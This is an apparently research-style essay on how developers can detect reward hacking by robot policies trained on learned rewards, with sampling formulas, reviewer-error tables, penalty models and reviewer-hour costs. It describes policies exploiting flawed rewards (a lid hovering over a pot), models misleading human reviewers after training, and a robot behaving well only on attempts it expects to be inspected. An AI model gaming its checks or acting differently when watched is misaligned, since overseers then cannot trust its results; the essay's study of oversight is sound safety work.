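The critique weakens the claim that ordinary training makes language models mislead people, but not the finding that reviewers approved more wrong outputs from the trained models. A reward model that lacks the evidence it needs may also be a fair comparison for robots, because a front camera can't show whether a lid is touching the pot. But the question-answering models misled people with invented evidence and consistent arguments, which robots don't normally produce. Agents that use computers do produce them, in their reasoning and final messages.

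There is much less evidence for robots. The simulated hand shows that a policy can learn to fool reviewers, but OpenAI didn't report how often people approved it. Goko and colleagues measured people's errors, but the robots they judged had not trained on those people's judgements. Neither study measured the same reviewers' errors before and after a robot trained on their labels.

### Better views and physical checks

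The obvious way to reveal a hidden gap is to add another camera. The judge in *PROVE* examines three views at six moments in the final second, so that a gripper blocking one view doesn't determine the verdict and an object has time to settle. For the lid, a side camera level with the rim would show the reviewer the gap that the front camera misses.

The reward model needs the side view as well. Otherwise it receives front images of 475 hovering lids labelled as failures and 18 resting lids labelled as successes, with nothing to distinguish them. Its best estimate for both would be a success probability of about 4%, so the correction would also remove nearly all the reward for putting the lid on. Even with both cameras, the policy may learn to put the lid in a wrong position that looks right from both, so it helps to keep some source of evidence that training never uses.

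A physical check provides such evidence. Before anyone resets the scene, a person can look at the pot from several sides or try to slide a sheet of paper under the lid. The robot can do part of the check by opening its gripper, moving its arm away and taking another picture. A lid that was held above the pot will then fall, and if it lands properly, the robot has covered the pot.

Physical checks take time because the robot has to wait. Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few judgements based on full information, which take more effort, with many easier ones based on partial information. A developer could have people review most lid attempts on video but inspect a random few in person. If the robot can detect which attempts a person will inspect, for instance because someone is standing by the table, it may learn to behave properly only on those attempts. The developer should therefore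 choose which attempts to inspect after they finish, or keep the inspector out of the robot's sight.

### More reviewers, and tests for them

Having several people review each episode helps catch careless mistakes. If three reviewers each wrongly approve 20% of failures, and their mistakes are independent, a majority will approve only about 10%. But if all three watch the same front-view video of a hovering lid, they will probably make the same mistake. The results of Wen's team support this, since training made most reviewers worse. Giving one of the three a different camera view would probably help more than adding a fourth reviewer who watches the same video.

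Developers can also test reviewers on clips with known outcomes. *RobotArena ∞* (2025), a benchmark that asks people which of two robots did better, begins with a quiz of ten video pairs, and only people who get at least eight right can continue. A reviewer who is right 70% of the time would still pass about 38% of such quizzes. People also know they are being tested, so the quiz measures how well they do when they are trying. Hiding such clips among the ordinary work gives a better measure of normal attention.

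Ideally, the developer takes the hidden clips from attempts whose outcomes someone has checked physically. Clips with obvious outcomes would test only whether the reviewer is paying attention. Using more clips also makes the estimated error rate more precise. If a reviewer approves 3 of 20 known failures, the estimated false positive rate is 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 38%. If the reviewer approves 15 of 100, the interval narrows to about 9% to 24%.

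These rates can correct an estimate of precision. If a reviewer approves a share *A* of the episodes, and test clips show that they approve a share *t* of successes and *f* of failures, the true share of successes is roughly

(*A* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*).

The reviewer approved about 42 of the 517 lid episodes, or 8.1%. With *t* at 95% and *f* at 5%, the formula gives a success rate of 3.5%, which matches the 18 real successes. The formula can't identify which of the 42 approvals are wrong, so the developer still can't safely use them as training labels.

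The correction also fails when the test clips are out of date. Suppose the policy now produces more convincing failures and the reviewer approves 10% of them, but the developer still assumes 5%. The formula then gives about 9%, more than twice the true share. The developer therefore needs new test clips from the current policy, including the kinds of failure that reviewers recently missed.

### Hiding the score

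Hiding the model's verdict from reviewers takes almost no effort, and several recent robot studies similarly withhold information from annotators. For *SC3-Eval* (2026), annotators judged real and computer-generated robot videos in random order, with the source removed from the file names. The researchers didn't report how many videos came from each source. For *DreamTrue* (2026), the annotators of generated videos didn't know which model had produced a clip or which version of the robot's policy it showed. Neither study compared these labels with labels from people who had the information, so they don't show how much withholding it helps.

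Hiding the reward model's score may not keep reviewers' verdicts independent if they see only top-scoring episodes, because they can guess that the model approved them all. Adding some rejected episodes would make that guess less reliable. Reviewers can still benefit from the model's reasons if they record a verdict before seeing them. The system can then show the reasons, let reviewers revise the verdict, and store both versions. A developer can recheck the changed verdicts to learn whether the reasons help or mislead.

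### Software that points to suspect clips

Long recordings are easier to review if software marks the moments that deserve attention. In *From Video Review to Measurement* (Choghari, Sansone and colleagues, 2026), Scale, which sells data services for training robots, describes how it uses such software to check recorded demonstrations. Human reviewers had rejected 7.1% of the demonstrations in one set of 4,088.

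When Scale gave a vision-language model the full rules and asked whether a whole clip should pass, the model rejected too many good clips if it saw full videos and missed most of the bad ones if it saw a few sampled frames. Scale got better results by asking about one kind of fault at a time and supplying the frames that would show it. For example, some recordings looked normal until the picture turned green in the last few frames, and the model could catch these once the software always included the end of the clip.

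Using first-person recordings of people doing tasks, Scale also tested what would happen if software approved the clips it was most confident about and people reviewed only the rest. When the software approved half the clips, it missed 4% of the faults in hand position and 17% of the cases where someone was leaning on something for support. When it approved 70%, it missed 52% of the leaning cases.

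The hardest fault to catch was a demonstration that made no sense as a task. In one recording, a person sprayed a knife instead of sharpening it, but the movement, lighting and length of the clip were all normal. Choghari and colleagues recommend using the software to direct human attention and never rejecting a clip without human confirmation. But their figures come from recorded demonstrations, and no policy had been trained to pass the checks. Most of these checks would not flag a hovering lid filmed in good light, with smooth movement and a normal ending.

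## How much checking is enough, and what does it cost?

How much checking a developer needs depends on whether the aim is to notice an exploit, measure how common it is, or make it unrewarding for the policy. If one in 20 of the lid attempts that the reward model accepted contains a hovering lid, a reviewer who watches 60 random accepted attempts will probably see one. But those 60 labels give only a rough estimate of how common hovering lids are. And if each label corrects the reward only for its own attempt, the labels will barely reduce the reward a policy gets from hovering lids over thousands of attempts.

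### Noticing an exploit

Suppose a share *q* of accepted episodes contain the exploit. A random accepted episode doesn't show it with probability 1 − *q*, and none of *n* random episodes show it with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The chance of seeing the exploit at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

Setting this to 95% gives *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *q*), which is about 3/*q* when *q* is small.

| Share of accepted episodes with the exploit | Random labels for a 95% chance of seeing it |
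|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The number of episodes to check hardly depends on the length of the run. A random sample of 59 works as well for two million accepted episodes as for two thousand, and a very small batch needs fewer.

Reviewers who miss some failures need larger samples. If they catch a share *r* of the failures they watch, *qr* replaces *q* in the formula. With *q* at 5%, a reviewer who catches half the failures needs 119 episodes. The reviewers in Wen's question-answering test caught only about 35% of wrong answers after training, and at that rate a reviewer would need 171 episodes. If the camera angle completely hides the gap under the lid, *r* is zero and more labels won't help.

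Reviewers also reject some real successes. A reviewer who rejects 5% of them will flag about three of 59 recordings even if the policy never exploits the reward model, so someone should watch the flagged recordings again before the developer changes the reward model.

The formula treats all accepted episodes as one pool. A system with 990 instructions, like the block-moving agent in AGILE, would need 58,410 labels to give the same assurance about each instruction. The formula also doesn't apply to top-scoring episodes, because they aren't a random sample.

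### Estimating its rate

Finding no failures in a random sample also gives an upper limit on the failure rate. The usual 95% limit is the rate at which a sample of *n* episodes would have only a 5% chance of containing no failures, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*. The limit is about 1% after 300 episodes without a failure and about 14% after 20. So even if a reviewer finds nothing wrong in 20 accepted episodes, as many as one in seven of all accepted episodes could still be failures.

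When the sample does contain failures, the developer needs an interval. In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a learned reward to select episodes for a robot policy to imitate. A video model, trained partly on real attempts, generated most of these episodes by predicting what the robot's cameras would show as the policy acted. A fine-tuned vision-language model then judged whether each clip showed success. The five kinds of task included stacking blocks and scooping snacks into a bowl.

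The vision-language model accepted too many failures when it just answered yes or no, so the researchers accepted a clip only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8. They compared the two rules on 40 trajectories (recorded or generated attempts) that they labelled by hand. The table adds 95% confidence intervals calculated from their counts.

| | Plain yes or no | Probability above 0.8 |
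|---|---|---|
| Accepted, of 40 | 23 | 12 |
| Precision | 15 of 23, or 65% (43% to 84%) | 10 of 12, or 83% (52% to 98%) |
| Failures accepted | 8 of 18, or 44% (22% to 69%) | 2 of 18, or 11% (1% to 35%) |
| Successes accepted | 15 of 22, or 68% (45% to 86%) | 10 of 22, or 45% (24% to 68%) |

A stricter threshold can't accept more failures than a looser one, so the fall from eight accepted failures to two isn't enough to show that precision improved. Precision improves only if the threshold removes a larger share of the failures than of the successes. Assuming that the 12 accepted trajectories were all among the original 23, the stricter threshold removed six of the eight failures and five of the 15 successes. Removing 11 of the 23 at random would leave two or fewer failures about 7% of the time. The threshold probably did improve precision, but 40 labels are too few to tell by how much.

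It also rejected 12 of the 22 real successes. Guo and colleagues could tolerate that because they generated 500 clips per task in each round and could make more. On a physical robot, each rejected success wastes a real attempt. The choice is consistent with Huang and colleagues' view that false positives do more harm than false negatives, but it doesn't test that view, because Guo and colleagues report no policy trained with the looser rule.

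Labels on generated clips can also be misleading because the video model may show a success where the real robot would have failed, and a reviewer who judged the clip correctly would then approve it. Guo and colleagues checked for this error on 50 clips with known real outcomes. A video model fine-tuned only on expert demonstrations showed success in 11 of 20 real failures. Adding the policy's own attempts to the training data reduced that to 1 of 20.

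After two rounds, the policy's average success rate over the five tasks rose from 46% to 86.8%, compared with 75.2% for a policy that imitated only real successes. These figures come from 50 real attempts per task, so they are better evidence that the reward model was good enough than the 40 labels are.

The number of labels needed rises quickly as the margin of error shrinks. If precision is near 90%, a developer needs about 140 labels to estimate it to within five percentage points, and about 3,500 to get within one.

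### When the estimate expires

An estimate of precision applies only to the policy at the time it was measured. Suppose the stricter rule in *VLAW* accepted 45% of successes and 11% of failures on every task. The policy initially drew a complete circle in 22% of attempts, which would give a precision of about 54%. By the end it succeeded in 78% of attempts, which would raise precision to about 94% with the same reward model and error rates.

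The error rates can change too, as they did when the lid policy learned to hover.

Pooling old labels with new ones can hide such a change. Suppose a developer reviews 20 accepted episodes at each of ten points in a run. The first nine samples contain no failures, and the tenth contains ten. The pooled failure rate is 5%, but the failure rate among the episodes the policy is now learning from is about 50%.

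Small changes in the failure rate are hard to detect even with separate samples. A developer needs about 430 labels at each date for an 80% chance of distinguishing a 5% failure rate from a 10% one, whereas a jump from 5% to 50% shows up clearly with 20 labels. Frequent small samples are therefore useful for catching an exploit that is spreading quickly, but not for measuring slow drift.

### Making exploitation unprofitable

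A simple model shows how much checking would discourage a policy that keeps exploiting a known mistake. Suppose a false success earns 1 if nobody checks it and −*c* if a reviewer catches it. An honest attempt earns *p* on average. The developer checks a random share *a* of accepted episodes, and reviewers catch a share *r* of the false successes they see, so each false success has a chance *ar* of being caught. Its average reward is

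(1 − *ar*) × 1 + *ar* × (−*c*) = 1 − *ar*(1 + *c*).

Exploitation stops paying once this falls below *p*, which happens when

*ar* > (1 − *p*) / (1 + *c*).

The table gives the share of accepted episodes to check when reviewers catch every false success.

| Average reward for honest effort | No penalty (*c* = 0) | *c* = 1 | *c* = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 98% | 49% | 9.8% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 35% | 7% |
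| 0.9 | 10% | 5% | 1% |

Early in training, an honest attempt at the lid rarely succeeds, so it earns little reward compared with the exploit, and the developer has to check many episodes. Reviewers' mistakes increase the share that must be checked. With *p* at 0.3 and reviewers who catch 35% of failures, as in Wen's test, a penalty of 9 requires checking 20% of episodes. A penalty of 1 requires checking all of them, and even then the exploit's expected reward only falls to that of an honest attempt.

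This calculation is only an illustration. It assumes that honest attempts are never penalised, and that the policy favours the behaviour with the highest average reward.

### Why a large penalty is not a free saving

Raising the penalty *c* from 1 to 9 cuts the required checks from 35% to 7%, but honest attempts can also incur the penalty. Suppose 30% of honest lid attempts succeed and another 10% fail but the reward model accepts them. If reviewers check every accepted attempt and *c* is 9, an honest attempt earns an average of 0.3 − 0.9 = −0.6. A robot that leaves the lid on the table earns 0, so it would learn not to try. If reviewers also wrongly reject 5% of real successes, the average reward for a success drops from 1 to 0.5.

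A large, rare penalty also makes rewards noisier. The exploit earns 0.3 on average both at *c* = 1 with 35% of episodes checked and at *c* = 9 with 7% checked. But with the larger penalty it usually earns 1 and occasionally −9, and the variance is about seven times as high. An algorithm would need about seven times as many episodes to estimate the average equally well, which means about 40% more checks in total, even at a fifth of the checking rate.

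Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, give evidence that penalties can fail even when they outweigh anything an agent could gain by incurring them. They trained agents on Atari games and declared certain events catastrophes, such as moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong. In one condition, agents received a penalty for each catastrophe but could still cause it. In Pong and the chase game Road Runner, the agents kept causing catastrophes even though the penalty was larger than the best total score they achieved.

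In Pong, the researchers traced this to forgetting. An agent that had learned to avoid the forbidden zone gradually forgot the penalty, entered the zone again and had to relearn the penalty. A lid robot could also forget. If the developer stops checking once the robot no longer leaves lids hovering, it may eventually start doing so again.

### Labels that also retrain the reward model

In the deterrence model, each label affects only the episode a person checked, whereas retraining the reward model also affects the rest. Suppose that after retraining the reward model accepts only a share *b* of hovering lids and gives the others 0. The condition becomes

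*ar* > (1 − *p*/*b*) / (1 + *c*).

With *p* at 0.3 and *c* at 1, lowering *b* from 100% to 50% reduces the required checking from 35% to 20%. When *b* is below 30%, hovering earns less than honest effort even with no further checks.

Checking 35% of 10,000 hovering attempts would require 3,500 labels. Retraining might need far fewer, but the number is hard to predict. In the rerun of Armstrong's video game, 40 well-chosen successes helped more than 720 extra failures.

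Saunders and colleagues show that a few hours of human labels can replace much longer human supervision. For the first 4.5 hours, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game and blocked any action that would cause a catastrophe. The researchers trained a classifier on these decisions, and it then did the blocking for 12 to 24 hours at full speed. In Pong and Space Invaders, the agents caused no catastrophes. The Pong classifier even stopped an agent that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

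The third game, Road Runner, was harder because the character could die in many ways. The classifier reduced deaths from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001, but the agent found situations that it misclassified. At the lower rate, a person would have to watch about 10,000 frames on average to collect one new example. Saunders and colleagues estimate that their method would take years of human time on other Atari games. But they aimed to prevent every error, which is far harder than keeping false positives rare enough for training to work.

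Few experiments vary the number of labels while keeping everything else the same. Moya and colleagues compared partial and full audits, but under unusually favourable conditions. PrefVLM and ROVED needed fewer labels, but those labels probably came from a program. Singh and colleagues tried only one query budget per task for VICE-RAQ. None of these results gives a number of labels that a developer could apply to a new robot.

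### Paying to see the reward

Another line of research includes a penalty for checking in the learning problem. In *Active Reinforcement Learning*, Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020) penalised an agent by a fixed amount each time it looked at its reward. The agent tries to maximise its total reward, including rewards it hasn't seen, minus these penalties.

When the agent chooses repeatedly among a fixed set of options, the best plan is to pay for checks at first and then stop for good. If a check isn't worth the fee at one step, it can't be worth it at the next, because the agent has learned nothing new and has less time left to use the result. But the agent would stop too early if it judged each check on its own, since a single result seldom changes which option seems best.

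Choosing between nearly equal options also leads to greater losses than in ordinary reinforcement learning. The agent loses almost nothing by trying the worse option, but it incurs the full penalty every time it checks. In the worst case, making a run 1,000 times as long multiplies the total loss by about 100, compared with about 32 when checking carries no penalty.

For tasks with many situations, Krueger and colleagues tried a rule that sets the number of looks at

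*N* = *kEV* / *m*,

where *E* is the number of episodes left, *V* the estimated gain per episode from knowing the reward, *m* the fee and *k* a constant that makes the agent more or less eager. Suppose the lid robot has 2,000 attempts left, and knowing whether a hovering lid counts would gain 0.05 successes per attempt. If a label costs as much as half a success is worth and *k* is 1, the rule suggests 200 labels. With 200 attempts left, it suggests 20.

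The same reasoning shows where labels are less useful. In one test environment, most situations were unavoidable, so knowing their rewards couldn't change what the agent did. Rules based on the value of information did better there because they skipped those situations. Similarly, every successful lid attempt must begin with grasping the lid, so a label on the grasp is less useful than one on the moment when the robot either lets go or keeps hovering.

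Krueger and colleagues call this work preliminary. In another environment, an agent that never paid the fee did remarkably well when the fee was high, which they attribute to the difficulty of the task and the agent's optimistic starting beliefs. Their tests used small, artificial problems in which the agent knew how its actions would change the situation.

An agent that is penalized for requesting feedback may never request it. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) illustrates this with a corridor that has a small coin near the agent and a large one at the far end. The agent can see a coin's value only after pressing a button, which incurs a penalty. Many algorithms explore by giving untested options a high estimated value until experience lowers it. In the corridor, such an agent keeps taking the nearer coin without pressing the button, so it never sees the coin's value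 and never corrects its high estimate. A lid robot penalized for calling a reviewer might avoid calling for the same reason, so the developer should decide which episodes people check.

Parisi and colleagues' method sends the agent to whatever it has tried least, unless it has already tried that often enough. The required number of tries grows with the logarithm of time. If a developer applied this rule to reviews with a threshold of 0.1, each known kind of episode would need a total of about 69 labels by 1,000 episodes and 92 by 10,000, so checks would become rarer but never stop.

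*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) recommends assuming the worst about outcomes the agent can't observe no matter how much it checks. For the lid, that would mean giving no reward to an attempt when no available view shows whether there is a gap.

This theory covers missing rewards better than false ones. An earlier convergence proof by Parisi and colleagues assumes a truthful monitor, meaning that the agent either sees the correct reward or sees that it is missing. A learned reward breaks that assumption because it gives the hovering lid a wrong score that looks like any other. The robot keeps learning from that score until someone checks.

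### Spreading checks over the run

The advice to check early and then stop also assumes that the options stay the same. A policy keeps producing new behaviour during training, so labels from the first day can't cover an exploit that first appears on the third.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) measured when exploits appear. They trained a small language model on scores from another language model, which judged each answer against a list of criteria. They then added a known flaw to the reward, such as a bonus for answers that praised themselves. Because they also recorded the score without the bonus, they could see when the trained model began to exploit the flaw.

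Exploitation developed in six of eight runs, and its estimated start ranged from step 68 to step 478, so a reviewer who checked only the first 60 steps would have found none. Once it started, it usually increased by at least 40% over the next 100 steps. The exception was exploitation of a bonus for a particular format that was hard for the model to produce.

The flaws that the policy exploited early tended to reward features found in good answers. In the run where exploitation began at step 68, the rewarded feature was about as common in good early answers as in poor ones. In the run where it began at step 478, the feature was much less common in good answers, so ordinary training probably discouraged it at first. For robots, this suggests checking early for exploits that resemble progress, such as bringing the lid near the pot, and later for ones that look nothing like it. The experiments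 used text, and the researchers planted the flaws, so the step numbers won't carry over.

Suppose a developer has 300 labels for a 500-step run. Using them all at the start would have missed every exploit Wang and colleagues observed. Using them all at the end would reveal the exploits, but only after the policy had trained on them for up to 430 steps. With 30 labels every 50 steps, the developer has a 96% chance at each review of seeing an exploit that appears in 10% of accepted episodes. If the exploit spreads as fast as most in the study, the developer should catch it within the next few reviews.

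Reviewers should also see some older episodes alongside the new ones. Wang and colleagues found that their detection software recognised a gradual change in style more easily when it compared early and late answers. Software that judged each step separately missed the exploit in three of the six runs. People may also struggle to notice a gradual change, such as lids hovering only slightly higher each week.

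The Pong agent of Christiano and colleagues did poorly when all its human comparisons came at the beginning, which also supports spreading labels out. Neither experiment shows how often people need to check, because neither compared different intervals with the same total number of labels.

### Could a short test replace all this?

In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) asked whether a person could test an agent once, as an examiner tests a driver, instead of sampling its behaviour indefinitely. They call an agent aligned if its behaviour is the best possible under the person's reward. Under certain assumptions, a person can determine exactly whether an agent is aligned with a short list of questions.

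Suppose a robot's reward depends only on whether the pot is closed, with weight *w*₁, and on how long the attempt takes, with a cost of *w*₂ per step. Placing the lid takes 50 steps and closes the pot, while hovering takes 40 and doesn't. The robot should prefer placing the lid if

*w*₁ − 10*w*₂ > 0.

Asking the robot which of the two it prefers is enough to find out. In a larger task, each comparison between a right and a wrong action gives an inequality like this one, and the test checks whether the robot's weights satisfy all of them. Many of the inequalities are redundant, so the test can be short.

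The test's assumptions rule out most robots trained on a learned reward. The test assumes that the agent acts perfectly on its reward, but a policy in training makes mistakes and forgets. It also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features that the person knows and shares. A reward model that rewards a lid hovering over a pot may have no feature for a closed pot, so the test would compare weights on the wrong features.

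The tester also has to be able to ask about rewards, values or preferences. Brown and colleagues show that a tester cannot verify an agent exactly by asking only about its actions, and recordings of episodes contain only actions. They also show that watching an agent in two specially built environments can be enough to verify its behaviour in infinitely many others. But that result still relies on the other assumptions, and a developer would have to build the environments.

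A developer can still use part of the idea by scoring a fixed set of recordings, such as matched pairs of hovering and resting lids, after every update to the reward model. This takes little effort and catches old mistakes that return, but it can't show that the reward model is safe from a trick nobody has recorded yet.

### Reviewer hours

The time needed per label varies far more than one would expect from the sampling formulas. The table is based on assumed times of one minute per robot recording and 47 minutes per computer episode, which is the average from Sun and colleagues' study.

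| Work | Labels | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| One review of 59 robot episodes | 59 | 1 |
| One review of 59 computer episodes, labelled as carefully as in Sun and colleagues' study | 59 | 46 |
| Lid robot, ten reviews of 40 episodes | 400 | 7 |
| 1,000 robot instructions, 59 episodes each, reviewed once | 59,000 | 980 |
| The same, at ten points in training | 590,000 | 9,800 |

For the lid robot, each review might cover 30 randomly chosen accepted episodes and ten top-scoring ones. Having a second reviewer check 80 of the 400 episodes would add about 1.3 hours, and physically checking 60 attempts at three minutes each would add three hours. Including the first reviewer's time, the total is about 11 hours, or $440 at an assumed $40 an hour.

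Sampling may not save any time on a run this small. If a person has to reset the scene by hand after each attempt, they are already there to see whether it succeeded. Pressing a key to record the result takes perhaps three seconds, so labelling all 2,000 attempts would take less than two hours. Guo and colleagues recorded success this way whenever they reset the robot. Their learned reward was useful for the roughly 5,000 clips generated over two rounds, which would have taken about 28 hours to watch at 20 seconds each.

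The Interactive Agents Team's 364,690 marked episodes are an example of a large annotation programme. With 1.2 raters per episode and five minutes per viewing, watching them all at normal speed would take about 36,500 hours, or roughly a year's work for 20 people. At the same assumed wage, this would cost about $1.5 million. The raters scanned the recordings, so the real cost was probably lower, though it would also have included training and quality control.

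With many instructions, a developer can save most of this time by accepting less certainty at each review. For 1,000 instructions, labelling one accepted attempt per instruction at each of ten reviews takes 10,000 labels, or about 170 hours instead of 9,800. If half the accepted attempts at an instruction use an exploit, a single review has a 50% chance of showing it. If the exploit persists at that rate through all ten reviews, the chance rises to 99.9%, but by then the policy may have been learning from it for most of the run.
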